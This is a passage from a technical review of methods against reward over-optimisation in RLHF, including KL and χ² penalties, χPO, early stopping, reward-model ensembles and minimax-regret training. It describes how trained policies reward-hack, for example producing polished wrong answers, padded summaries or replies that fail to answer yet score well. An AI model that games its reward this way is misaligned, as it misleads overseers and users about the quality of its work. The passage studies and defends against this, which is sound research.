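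A policy can raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t while keeping their relative frequencies the same. For large t, these responses add at least about c to the mean proxy reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(r > t)). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, while the gain remains at least about c, however large c is.

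Suppose the proxy reward r exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the trusted policy, and a new policy raises that probability to c/t, with c = 10. At t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, which increases the mean proxy reward by 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the gain is still 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with P(r > t) = e^(−t), the gain would be 10 and the divergence would stay close to 10 nats at both thresholds.

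If true value is light-tailed, its mean cannot rise much above the reference policy's without a larger KL divergence, and any gain vanishes as the divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. The name is a little strong, since the policy is still almost the same as the reference and would be much worse only if its rare high-scoring responses were disasters.

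The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β is more likely to increase both proxy reward and KL divergence, and that true value might increase too. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target. The policy can then gain proxy reward by making its rare errors more extreme, and they expect it to give up quality to do so.

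Measuring KL over states and actions, which ORPO could do, would not remove the problem. Changing to χ² removes this particular route if the proxy reward has finite variance under the reference policy, because the gain in proxy reward is then at most the reward's standard deviation under that policy times √χ². In the example with the 1/t³ tail, χ² is 100,000 at t = 1,000 and keeps growing with t.

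Light-tailed errors can be much less harmful. The KL-optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), the product of exp(u/β) for the true value and exp(e/β) for the error. If the error is independent of the true value under the reference policy, the error factor does not affect the distribution of u, so a smaller β moves the policy towards better responses. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the mean true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

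Independence is a strong assumption, and it can't be replaced by the weaker condition that errors average zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true value u is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy is exact except when u lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with variance 4. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre outputs with large errors, and stricter selection stops improving the true value.

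Heavy tails are a problem for selection as well. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error in the score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the score threshold rises, the mean true value of the selected outputs approaches the mean before selection. A quantiliser raises this threshold as q shrinks, so its cap limits the harm but does not ensure any benefit.

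### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama text. Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous.

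Sampling gives little information about the far tail, so the experiments also included an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. Llama was so unlikely to produce the best sequence found that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats. The mean proxy reward would rise by only about 0.026, far less than ordinary selection could gain with the same divergence.

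This is reassuring about the extreme case, though only for two fairly small models, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. It also doesn't explain why Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation, which Kwa and colleagues' theorem rules out when errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value, but OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

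Developers could prevent catastrophic Goodhart by clipping the reward so that no score is extreme. But sometimes the true objective also has heavy tails. Clipping could then give a stock-trading agent, for example, the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### χ²-regularised preference optimisation

The previous section derived a χ² penalty from the worst reward that fits a known correlation. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) derive a similar penalty in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* by analysing the statistics of learning from a fixed set of comparisons. They show that χ² indicates how accurate a reward model trained on the reference policy's responses will be on another policy's responses.

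Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log w with w + log w, which corresponds to penalising χ² and KL together. The KL penalty is needed because a χ² penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula that lets DPO do without a separate reward model then no longer applies.

If true rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. Under the combined penalty, the limit is 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. With R = 5 and β = 0.5, these expressions equal about 22,000 and 11.

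Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability and a suitable β, χPO's policy falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most

K · √(C/n)

where n is the number of human comparisons and C is 1 + χ² for the comparison policy. K depends on the range of rewards and the number of candidate policies. In the table above, C is 1.11 for the ordinary improvement and 101 for the exploit, so the same guarantee against the second policy takes about 90 times as much data. χPO can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well. DPO's guarantee requires data that cover every candidate policy, including bad ones, and Huang and colleagues construct a case in which every value of β makes DPO either over-optimise or stay too close to the reference.

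The theorem needs several conditions:

- The compared responses come from the reference policy, and people choose between them as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with a bounded true reward.
- The candidate policies include the optimal one under the combined penalty.
- The rewards implied by the candidate policies have a bounded range, which developers can enforce by clipping.

The best β also depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. A default β still gives a guarantee, but the shortfall then grows with C instead of √C. K contains a factor of e^(2R), about 22,000 when R = 5, so the bound is more useful for showing how the need for data grows with C than for estimating how many comparisons a real project needs.

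A more basic limitation is that the theorem's true reward is whatever reward explains people's choices. If the people comparing answers mistake polished wrong answers for correct ones, χPO will learn to produce such answers, and collecting more comparisons won't help.

The four-response example shows how much the form of the limit can matter. For each method, the table gives the setting with the highest mean true value.

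| Limit | Best setting | Polished wrong answer | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β = 1 | 18% | 2.32 |
| χ² penalty | coefficient 0.09 | 17% | 3.33 |
| Quantiliser | q = 0.11 | 9% | 3.64 |

The KL and χ² policies give the polished wrong answer about equally often. The χ² policy gives the concise correct answer the rest of the time, while the KL policy still gives the rambling answer 36% of the time and the evasive one 6%. The example favours the χ² penalty and the quantiliser because the example's one large error is on a rare response. If the limit is loose enough, all three methods give only the polished wrong answer, and a developer who couldn't see the true values would not know when to stop loosening it.

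### Early stopping

A KL penalty may do no more than end training sooner. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, β, in their gold-model experiment, a higher β made the policy settle closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from it. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

If so, the developer could drop the penalty and decide when to stop training instead. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy by its occupancy measure, a point in a space with one dimension for each state–action pair. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along the face in whichever direction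 still raises the proxy fastest.

Let θ be the largest angle the developer thinks possible between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. A step at angle φ to the proxy's direction can reduce the true reward only if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, or equivalently, if the step's proxy gain per unit of distance is below sin θ times its maximum. Training should stop when the gain falls below this threshold, which is half the maximum if θ is 30 degrees and 87% of it if θ is 60 degrees. Under steepest ascent, φ only grows as training continues, so later steps would be no safer.

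Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random decision problems. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as any reward within θ of the proxy could start to fall, even though most such rewards would have kept rising.

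So early stopping still requires a number, θ, that describes the proxy's error. If the developer's θ is too large, training only stops sooner than necessary, but if it is too small, the policy may end up as bad as with no rule at all. The rule also requires occupancy measures, which take a lot of computation to estimate in large environments.

### The cost of a tight limit

One objection to all these methods is that they also block real improvement. If the one-in-a-million response were a correct proof of a hard theorem, raising its probability to 1% would still add 100 to χ². And people may most want advanced AI to do things that no trusted policy does.

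Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that the promise of superintelligence is in doing what humans don't know how to do, but still argue for restraint because a designer can convey only limited information about what they want. A sufficiently capable agent searches a vast space of outcomes for the one that scores highest on the resulting proxy, and ruling out every bad outcome would take more information than a designer could practically provide. Less capable agents don't pose the same risk; an untrained robot, for example, just falls over.

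On this view, the danger comes from the agent's competence. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The argument depends on their assumption that acting without any knowledge is far safer than competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. That is plausible for a system that runs a power grid, one of their examples, but less plausible for a chatbot answering a single question, because even the worst answer usually does limited harm.

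A more practical reply to the objection is to move the limit in stages. Developers can allow a small departure, have people check the new responses, and then treat the improved policy as the next reference. Huang and colleagues note that collecting such feedback is costly and often impractical. But the checking is essential, because without it two rounds of quantilising with q = 0.1 can make a harmful action 100 times as likely.

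Developers can also apply the limit only where it is needed. MIRI describes a version of quantilisation that requires low impact only within a restricted domain, so the system can optimise more freely elsewhere. The penalties above are less selective because they give two equally rare responses the same penalty, even if the reward model's score is well supported for one and a guess for the other.

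## Lowering reward where reward models disagree

A reward model's score does not show whether the model was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none. Developers can get a rough indication by training an *ensemble* of several reward models and comparing their scores. The members may share all their training data and differ only in their random seeds, which set some of the initial weights and the order of the data. The training data push the members towards similar scores on familiar responses, but their scores can diverge on unfamiliar ones. A penalty based on the spread of scores therefore lowers the reward mainly for responses whose scores have little support in the data.

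### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the members' scores into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, or lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where the developer chooses λ

The mean is not pessimistic, because optimisation can exploit a single faulty model. If four models score a bad response at 0 and a fifth scores it at 10, the mean is 2. Taking the minimum applies Wald's maximin rule to each response separately, with the ensemble as the uncertainty set. It works as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. The variance rule is more adjustable, but λ needs tuning.

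Comparing different models' scores also requires a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry fitting does not set. If one model scores everything five points lower than the rest, the minimum across models is that model's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each compared pair towards a sum of zero.

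### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Let p be the distribution that gives every model's score equal weight. An adversary can shift weight towards the low scores by choosing another distribution Q, but pays for the shift in KL divergence:

effective reward = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

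Let Q* be the distribution proportional to p · exp(−r/β). Writing out the logarithms shows that the expression in braces equals

β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Only the first term depends on Q, and it is never negative, so the adversary's best choice is Q = Q*. What remains is

effective reward = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

For large β, the formula is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so it tends to the mean as β grows. This approximation is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β), and it is exact if the scores are normally distributed. As β approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the average inside the logarithm, so the formula tends to the minimum.

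Suppose eight of ten models score a suspect response at 3 and the other two at −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | −0.60 | −2.92 |

The two columns agree when β is large. At β = 1 the variance rule isn't cautious enough, because variance doesn't depend on whether the outlying scores are high or low, and here they are low. At β = 0.25 the rule gives −2.92, which is below every model's score, so no weighted average of the ten scores could equal it.

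The optimal policy multiplies a response's reference probability by the factor exp(r/β). At β = 1, this factor is 20 for eight of the models and 0.37 for the other two. The exact formula uses the harmonic mean of these ten factors, which is 1.7, while averaging the scores is equivalent to using their geometric mean, which is 9.

Lowering the reward under uncertainty needs a reason beyond the uncertainty itself, such as a belief that overrated responses do more harm than missed good ones, or that the ensemble's disagreement understates its possible error. A developer who wanted the highest expected reward would use the mean. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version of the formula with both signs reversed, in which uncertainty raises the effective reward (to 2.78 in the example at β = 1).

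### Ensembles in the gold-model experiment

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five proxies. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to simulate disagreement among human annotators, who typically agree only 60–75% of the time.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. The mean rule still over-optimised when labels were noisy, but the minimum and variance rules did not. Under PPO, those two rules reduced but did not stop over-optimisation. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it with no visible loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty 20 times as large, and the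 resulting policy was considerably worse.

These results don't support Hahami and colleagues' default of λ = 1/(2β). At β = 0.01, the default would set λ to 50, whereas 0.5 worked best for best-of-n. Hahami and colleagues tie λ to the policy's β for simplicity and note that the two settings need not match. They trained no policies to test the default. They also recommend the variance rule over the exact formula for small ensembles, because five models are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. But with five models, the estimate of the variance is itself typically off by about 71%.

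The experiment also used a mild kind of label noise. Random flips don't favour any particular kind of response, whereas real raters tend to make the same mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models per task and size. Each set of 25 had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Optimisation exposed differences that were not visible in held-out accuracy. When one model picked the best of several responses, models with a different pretraining seed scored its choice much lower than models with the same seed did. For summaries and dialogue, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best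 of 16 responses more than half the time.

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds therefore generalised better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, and both outperformed single models. However, repeating pretraining takes more compute than repeating fine-tuning. The models in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared the same pretraining, so the ensembles were probably less diverse than they could have been. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum score worked less well than the other rules they tried. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum does badly when the ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated, because it discards every score but one.

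Even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote overly short summaries, those trained for general quality wrote overly long ones, and chatbots overused stock answer formats. In one case, every reward model in the ensemble gave a positive score to a long reply that failed to answer the user.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

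Developers can also estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. A typical reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and its last layer calculates the score as a weighted sum of them. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, assume that the embedding is reliable and that errors come mainly from the weights. For a response with embedding e, they define the uncertainty as

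U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

M is the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b is a scale factor. U is small if the data contain many responses with similar embeddings. If 10,000 training responses had one feature and only four had another, U would be about b/100 for a new response with the common feature and b/2 for one with the rare feature. The proof that U bounds the error assumes an infinitely wide network, so experiments are needed to show whether U works for real networks.

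Zhang and colleagues tested whether U rose with the gap between proxy and gold scores during PPO training. It did on both of their datasets, and so did the variance among the scores of three 7-billion-parameter reward models. With three 3-billion-parameter models, variance correlated much less strongly with the gap. The correlation was negative on summaries of Reddit posts, so weaker models can agree more closely as their scores become less accurate.

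AdvPO trains the policy against the worst set of the reward model's last-layer weights within a confidence region. The same weights must apply to all responses, which makes the method less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. AdvPO also subtracts the reward of reference answers, such as good human-written ones. In comparisons that GPT-4 and human raters judged together, its summaries beat those from the 3-billion-parameter ensemble 77% of the time and lost 20%. Against the 7-billion-parameter ensemble, they won 60% and lost 33%. AdvPO also beat a version without reference answers by 74% to 17%, which suggests that these answers account for much of its advantage.

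### Newer head-to-head tests

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) criticise AdvPO's single adversary. They show that a plain worst case over the last-layer weights gives a correction in one direction shared by all responses, so it does not separate reliable scores from unreliable ones.

Their own method, SignCert-PO, builds on a training algorithm called Dr.GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Training makes a response more likely if it is above average and less likely if it is below. SignCert-PO calculates how far the last-layer weights would have to move to put the response on the other side of the average:

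Δ = |score − group average| / ‖embedding − average embedding‖

It then multiplies the response's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of weight error to guard against. A response whose Δ is four times ε keeps 75% of its influence. If Δ is less than ε, the factor is negative and the update reverses direction.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a gold model rated the trained policy's response higher than a human-written one. The ensemble used the variance rule with three reward models.

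| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO alone | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
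| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than Dr.GRPO alone on all four summary tasks, and with Pythia 1B it left the policy worse than before training. On the instruction tasks, it did better than Dr.GRPO alone, but only kept the policy about as good as it was before training. These results are much worse than those in Coste and colleagues' experiments, possibly because Ono and colleagues gave the ensemble smaller reward models to keep the total size equal. However, the ensemble still did poorly with Pythia 1B when its reward models were larger.

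SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. In the sixth, BSPO, a method that modifies reward-model training, did best with 78.3%. Many of the baseline figures, including four of the ensemble's six, come from a single run. The researchers also tuned every method by the gold model's win rate, which a developer could not observe. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, because with β = 0.001 its gold reward collapsed, as Dr.GRPO's did.

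Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalise unfamiliar responses instead of uncertain scores. They train a reward model, InfoRM, to compress each response into a short code that keeps only what helps predict preferences. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking had codes far from those of the starting policy's responses, so the researchers subtract a penalty for that distance. On helpfulness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one trained on an ensemble's mean by 38% to 20%, with the rest ties. The margins were wider against the minimum (50% to 16%) and the variance rule (49% to 17%).

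No ensemble rule was consistently best in these comparisons. The mean was the strongest of the three with Qwen and Mistral, and the minimum was the strongest with Llama 2. On harmlessness prompts, a single ordinary reward model with a KL penalty came closer to the new method's performance than any of the ensembles did with these three models. GPT-4 judged every comparison, so any bias it has affects all of these results.

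The largest reported improvement comes from a toy problem. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) divides an action's estimated value by one plus a weighted sum of two spreads, one among value estimates and one among three simulated annotators. In a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that give a misleading reward, this reduced trap visits over 100 episodes by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. But the agent's average reward was only 1.23, and reaching the goal earned 10, so it may have avoided the traps without often reaching the goal. When an action's value is negative, the division also raises its score towards zero as uncertainty grows, when it should lower it. Singha also simply assumes that the reward error is bounded by a function of the uncertainty.

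Developers can use an ensemble to correct the reward model as well as to penalise the policy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that searches for poor responses that reward models score highly and adds them to the training data. The method found such responses for leading reward models, and the additional training made RLHF more stable and improved its results. Adv-RM requires about three times as much computation as standard RLHF. It also relies on an ensemble to identify poor responses, so it can miss those that every member overrates.

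### Errors that every model shares

All the ensemble methods assume that models disagree where they are wrong. But if the raters favoured polished answers, every model trained on their choices may learn to reward polish. Suppose ten such models all give the polished wrong answer in the four-response example a score of 5. The variance is then zero, and the mean, the minimum and the exact formula all give 5 at every β.

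Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise. Let each of k models' errors be the sum of a shared part s and an individual part uⱼ, all independent, with the individual parts equally variable. Then

variance of the averaged error = Var(s) + Var(u)/k

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/k) · Var(u)

where disagreement is the variance of the k scores. Averaging reduces only the individual errors, and disagreement measures only those. With Var(s) = 0.25 and Var(u) = 1, moving from one model to five cuts the error variance from 1.25 to 0.45, but no number of further models can bring it below 0.25. The expected disagreement among five models is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if the shared errors were a hundred times as variable.

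However a developer uses the reward models' scores, the scores alone cannot distinguish a truly good response from one that every model overrates by the same amount. Each score is the true value plus that model's error, so adding any function h of the response to the true value and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

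More optimisation makes the shared error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab show that if the averaged error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, best-of-n overstates the chosen response's value by at most √(2v · log n) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. In the example, a variance of 0.25 remains even after averaging infinitely many models. With v = 0.25, the bound is 1.2 points for 16 draws and 2.1 points for 10,000.

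For the same reason, the evidence that uncertainty tracks error is weaker than it looks. The tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Ono and colleagues used gold models, so they did not include mistakes in the labels themselves. The only errors to detect were failures to learn the gold model's preferences, which disagreement can plausibly reveal.

### Diversity, calibration and new labels

Developers could make the reward models more different from one another. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support using different pretraining seeds, and developers could also combine different model families or groups of raters. But Afrin and Shihab cite evidence that large models from different families often fail on the same items, and correlated errors limit the benefit of adding models. If any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten models reduce the error variance only as much as 1.8 independent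 models would, and a hundred reduce it less than two independent models would.

Hahami and colleagues emphasise *calibration*, meaning that the estimated uncertainty should match how often and how badly the scores are wrong. Standard preference data record a 51% preference and a 99% one as the same choice. They suggest collecting raters' degrees of confidence and training with the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. This would help a reward model represent close calls, but it would not correct mistakes that raters make confidently.

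Correcting errors that all the reward models share requires new information. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving (2022) found that collecting labels where the ensemble disagrees most was no better than choosing responses at random. This method would also miss shared errors, which are on responses that all the models score highly. Developers would have to check a sample of those responses too, using people or tests that do not share the original raters' weakness.

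Checking reward models against a stronger outside judge can make their shared error look larger than it is. If a developer estimates each model's error by subtracting the judge's score from the model's, any noise in the judge's score enters every estimate equally and can't be distinguished from an error that the models share. In the example with five models, where the averaged error has a variance of 0.45, a judge with noise of variance 0.5 would make that variance appear to be 0.95.

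Afrin and Shihab's solution is to use two outside checks whose errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. The developer estimates each model's error against each check, then takes the covariance between the two sets of estimates, in which the checks' own noise cancels on average. Afrin and Shihab recommend checks that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, because two similar language models may share errors. A developer may well have an exact verifier for mathematical answers, but both checks on tone or tact would have to rely on somebody's judgement.

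## Over-caution and the alternative of minimising worst-case regret

Caution sacrifices performance when the proxy turns out to be right. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2001) discuss this loss in linear optimisation with uncertain data. A planner accepts a solution that is slightly worse for the expected data so that it stays workable and nearly optimal if the data change. Bertsimas and Sim call the value given up the *price of robustness*, and look for ways to reduce it by adjusting how conservative the solution is.

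Worst-case optimisation can be too cautious when every option could turn out badly. If the worst cases are all equally bad, maximin ignores evidence about which option is probably better. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes, while an adversary collected the mazes with the lowest returns. In some mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy scored zero. These made up about 80% of the adversary's collection in most runs, although random generation produced them only 7–18% of the time. The mouse did not learn to solve even ordinary mazes.

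### Worst-case regret

A policy's *regret* under a reward function is the gap between its result and that of the best policy under the same reward function. An unsolvable maze causes no regret, because no policy could have done better. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest:

minimise over π: max over R in U of { max over π′ of E_π′[R] − E_π[R] }

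The max-min method for correlated proxies partly resembles regret minimisation, since it measures a policy's improvement over a fixed reference policy. Regret instead compares the policy with the best one for each reward function.

Suppose a prompt has two responses with proxy rewards of 1 and 0.6, and the true rewards may differ from these by a total of δ = 1. Let πᵢ be the probability of response i and rᵢ its proxy reward. To make the policy's value as low as possible, the adversary spends the whole budget on lowering the most probable response:

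worst value = Σ πᵢrᵢ − δ · max πᵢ

For regret, the adversary wants some response i to look like a missed opportunity. Raising its reward by δ adds δ to the result of always giving it, but only δπᵢ to the current policy's result, so the gap widens by δ(1 − πᵢ). Lowering another response instead widens the gap by no more than that. Taking the worst choice of i gives

worst regret = δ + max (rᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢrᵢ

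| Method | Probability of first response | Expected proxy reward | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimisation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| DRO (best worst value) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Minimax regret | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

For the even split, the worst value is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the worst regret is 1 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. At a probability of 0.7, rᵢ − δπᵢ is 0.3 for both responses, so the worst value is 0.88 − 0.7 = 0.18 and the worst regret is 1 + 0.3 − 0.88 = 0.42.

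DRO has the highest worst-case value of the three policies but also the largest worst-case regret. Its regret is high if the first response is really worth 2, because always giving that response would earn 2, while DRO's even split earns only 1.3. If the proxy is exactly right, DRO loses 0.2 and the regret policy loses 0.12.

The two methods also behave differently as δ grows. Up to δ = 0.4, both always give the first response. Just above 0.4, DRO jumps to an even split and stays there for all larger δ, so the proxy's preference for the first response no longer affects its policy. The regret policy gives the first response with probability 0.5 + 0.2/δ, which falls gradually to 0.6 at δ = 2 and 0.55 at δ = 4.

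### Regret optimisation for RLHF

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies this idea to language models. People differ in what they like, so the unknown objective is a probability distribution over reward functions. The *Wasserstein distance* between two such distributions is, in its simplest form, the smallest average change that would turn rewards drawn from one into those drawn from the other. Here the change is the sum of the absolute differences in reward over all responses to a prompt. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance δ of the reward model.

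A policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward that people give each response, so this set reduces to the one allowed by the budget in the two-response example. It contains the average rewards whose differences from the proxy rewards add up to at most δ.

If the policy can set its probabilities separately for each prompt, the exact solution has a form called *water-filling*. Each response other than the top-scoring one gets probability (rᵢ − t)/δ if its score rᵢ is above a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The top-scoring response gets the rest. In the example, t is 0.3, so the second response gets 0.3. As δ grows, the threshold falls, more responses receive some probability, and the policy approaches a uniform distribution. Most of a language model's possible responses are gibberish, so a very large δ would be useless.

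Training can't list every response, so Wang and colleagues turn the solution into a bonus. Minimising worst regret is the same as maximising

Σ πᵢrᵢ − max (rᵢ − δπᵢ)

The derivative with respect to πᵢ is rᵢ, plus δ if response i has the largest rᵢ − δπᵢ. So developers can train as usual after adding δ to the reward of that one response. If the policy always gave the first response in the example, the rewards would be 1 and 1.6, and training would move it towards the second response. If it gave each response half the time, the bonus would go to the first response instead. Training settles where the policy gives the first response with probability 0.7.

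The main version of the method shares the bonus among several responses. Its δ grows as the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy increases and the reward model becomes less reliable. The method runs on GRPO, of which Dr.GRPO is a variant.

### Results against a gold scorer

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from Anthropic's public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The proxy was a 184-million-parameter DeBERTa reward model, and the gold model was a larger one. They first fine-tuned the proxy on response pairs labelled by the gold model, after which the two agreed on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs. Every method ran for 300 updates without a KL penalty. The table shows average gains over the starting policy across five runs.

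| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at peak | KL at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, shared bonus, growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Regret, single bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

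Standard DRO came last, well below training with no protection. This fits the criticism that it is over-cautious, because it penalises the most probable response however good that response is. But the comparison isn't quite even, because DRO used a fixed δ, while the best regret version used a δ that grew during training.

The regret method raises the peak but does not remove the decline that follows. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods can deteriorate once the policy drifts too far, and they needed the gold model to locate each peak.

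The gold model never updated a policy directly, but it labelled the proxy's training data and guided the choice of δ and other settings. This probably makes the results more favourable than a developer could expect with human preferences. The advantage also depends on the proxy's quality. The methods finished much closer together when the proxy was a larger reward model that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs.

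It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the bonus. The single-bonus version, which is closest to the theory, peaked below GRPO. In the shared version, with 16 responses per prompt, each response's bonus is 16·δ·w·p, where p is the response's share of the group's total probability. The weight w is proportional to exp((r − δp)/τ)/p, where τ controls how widely the bonus spreads. If one response is much less probable than the rest, it gets nearly all the weight, but its bonus is still small because its p is tiny. The other responses get small bonuses because they have little weight. With equal scores, δ = 40 and τ = 2, sixteen equally probable responses would each get a bonus of 2.5. If one of them were a thousand times less probable than the others, no bonus would exceed 0.05. Much larger gaps are likely among responses of up to 128 tokens, so unless the code departs from the published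 formula, the bonus may often have been close to zero.

### When the top-ranked response is the mistake

Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy's true value is at least as high as DRO's at every δ. However, ordinary optimisation would do best in that case, because it always gives the top-ranked response. A defence matters more when the top-ranked response is a mistake.

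In the four-response example, the reward model's errors add up to 5.5 points, so δ = 5.5 is the smallest budget that includes the true values. DRO then splits its probability equally between the polished wrong answer and the two correct ones, for a mean true value of 2.0. The regret policy gives the polished wrong answer 61% of the time, and its mean true value is only 1.45. It does worse here because it relies more on the proxy's ranking, which wrongly puts that answer first.

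Neither policy does as well as the best KL-penalised one, which reached 2.32. The uncertainty set does not depend on how often the reference policy gives each response, so the polished wrong answer's 1% reference probability does not count against it. If training starts from the reference policy, the polished wrong answer gets the single bonus because it has a high score and a low probability. A χ² penalty would instead push the policy away from that answer.

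### Minimax regret against goal misgeneralisation

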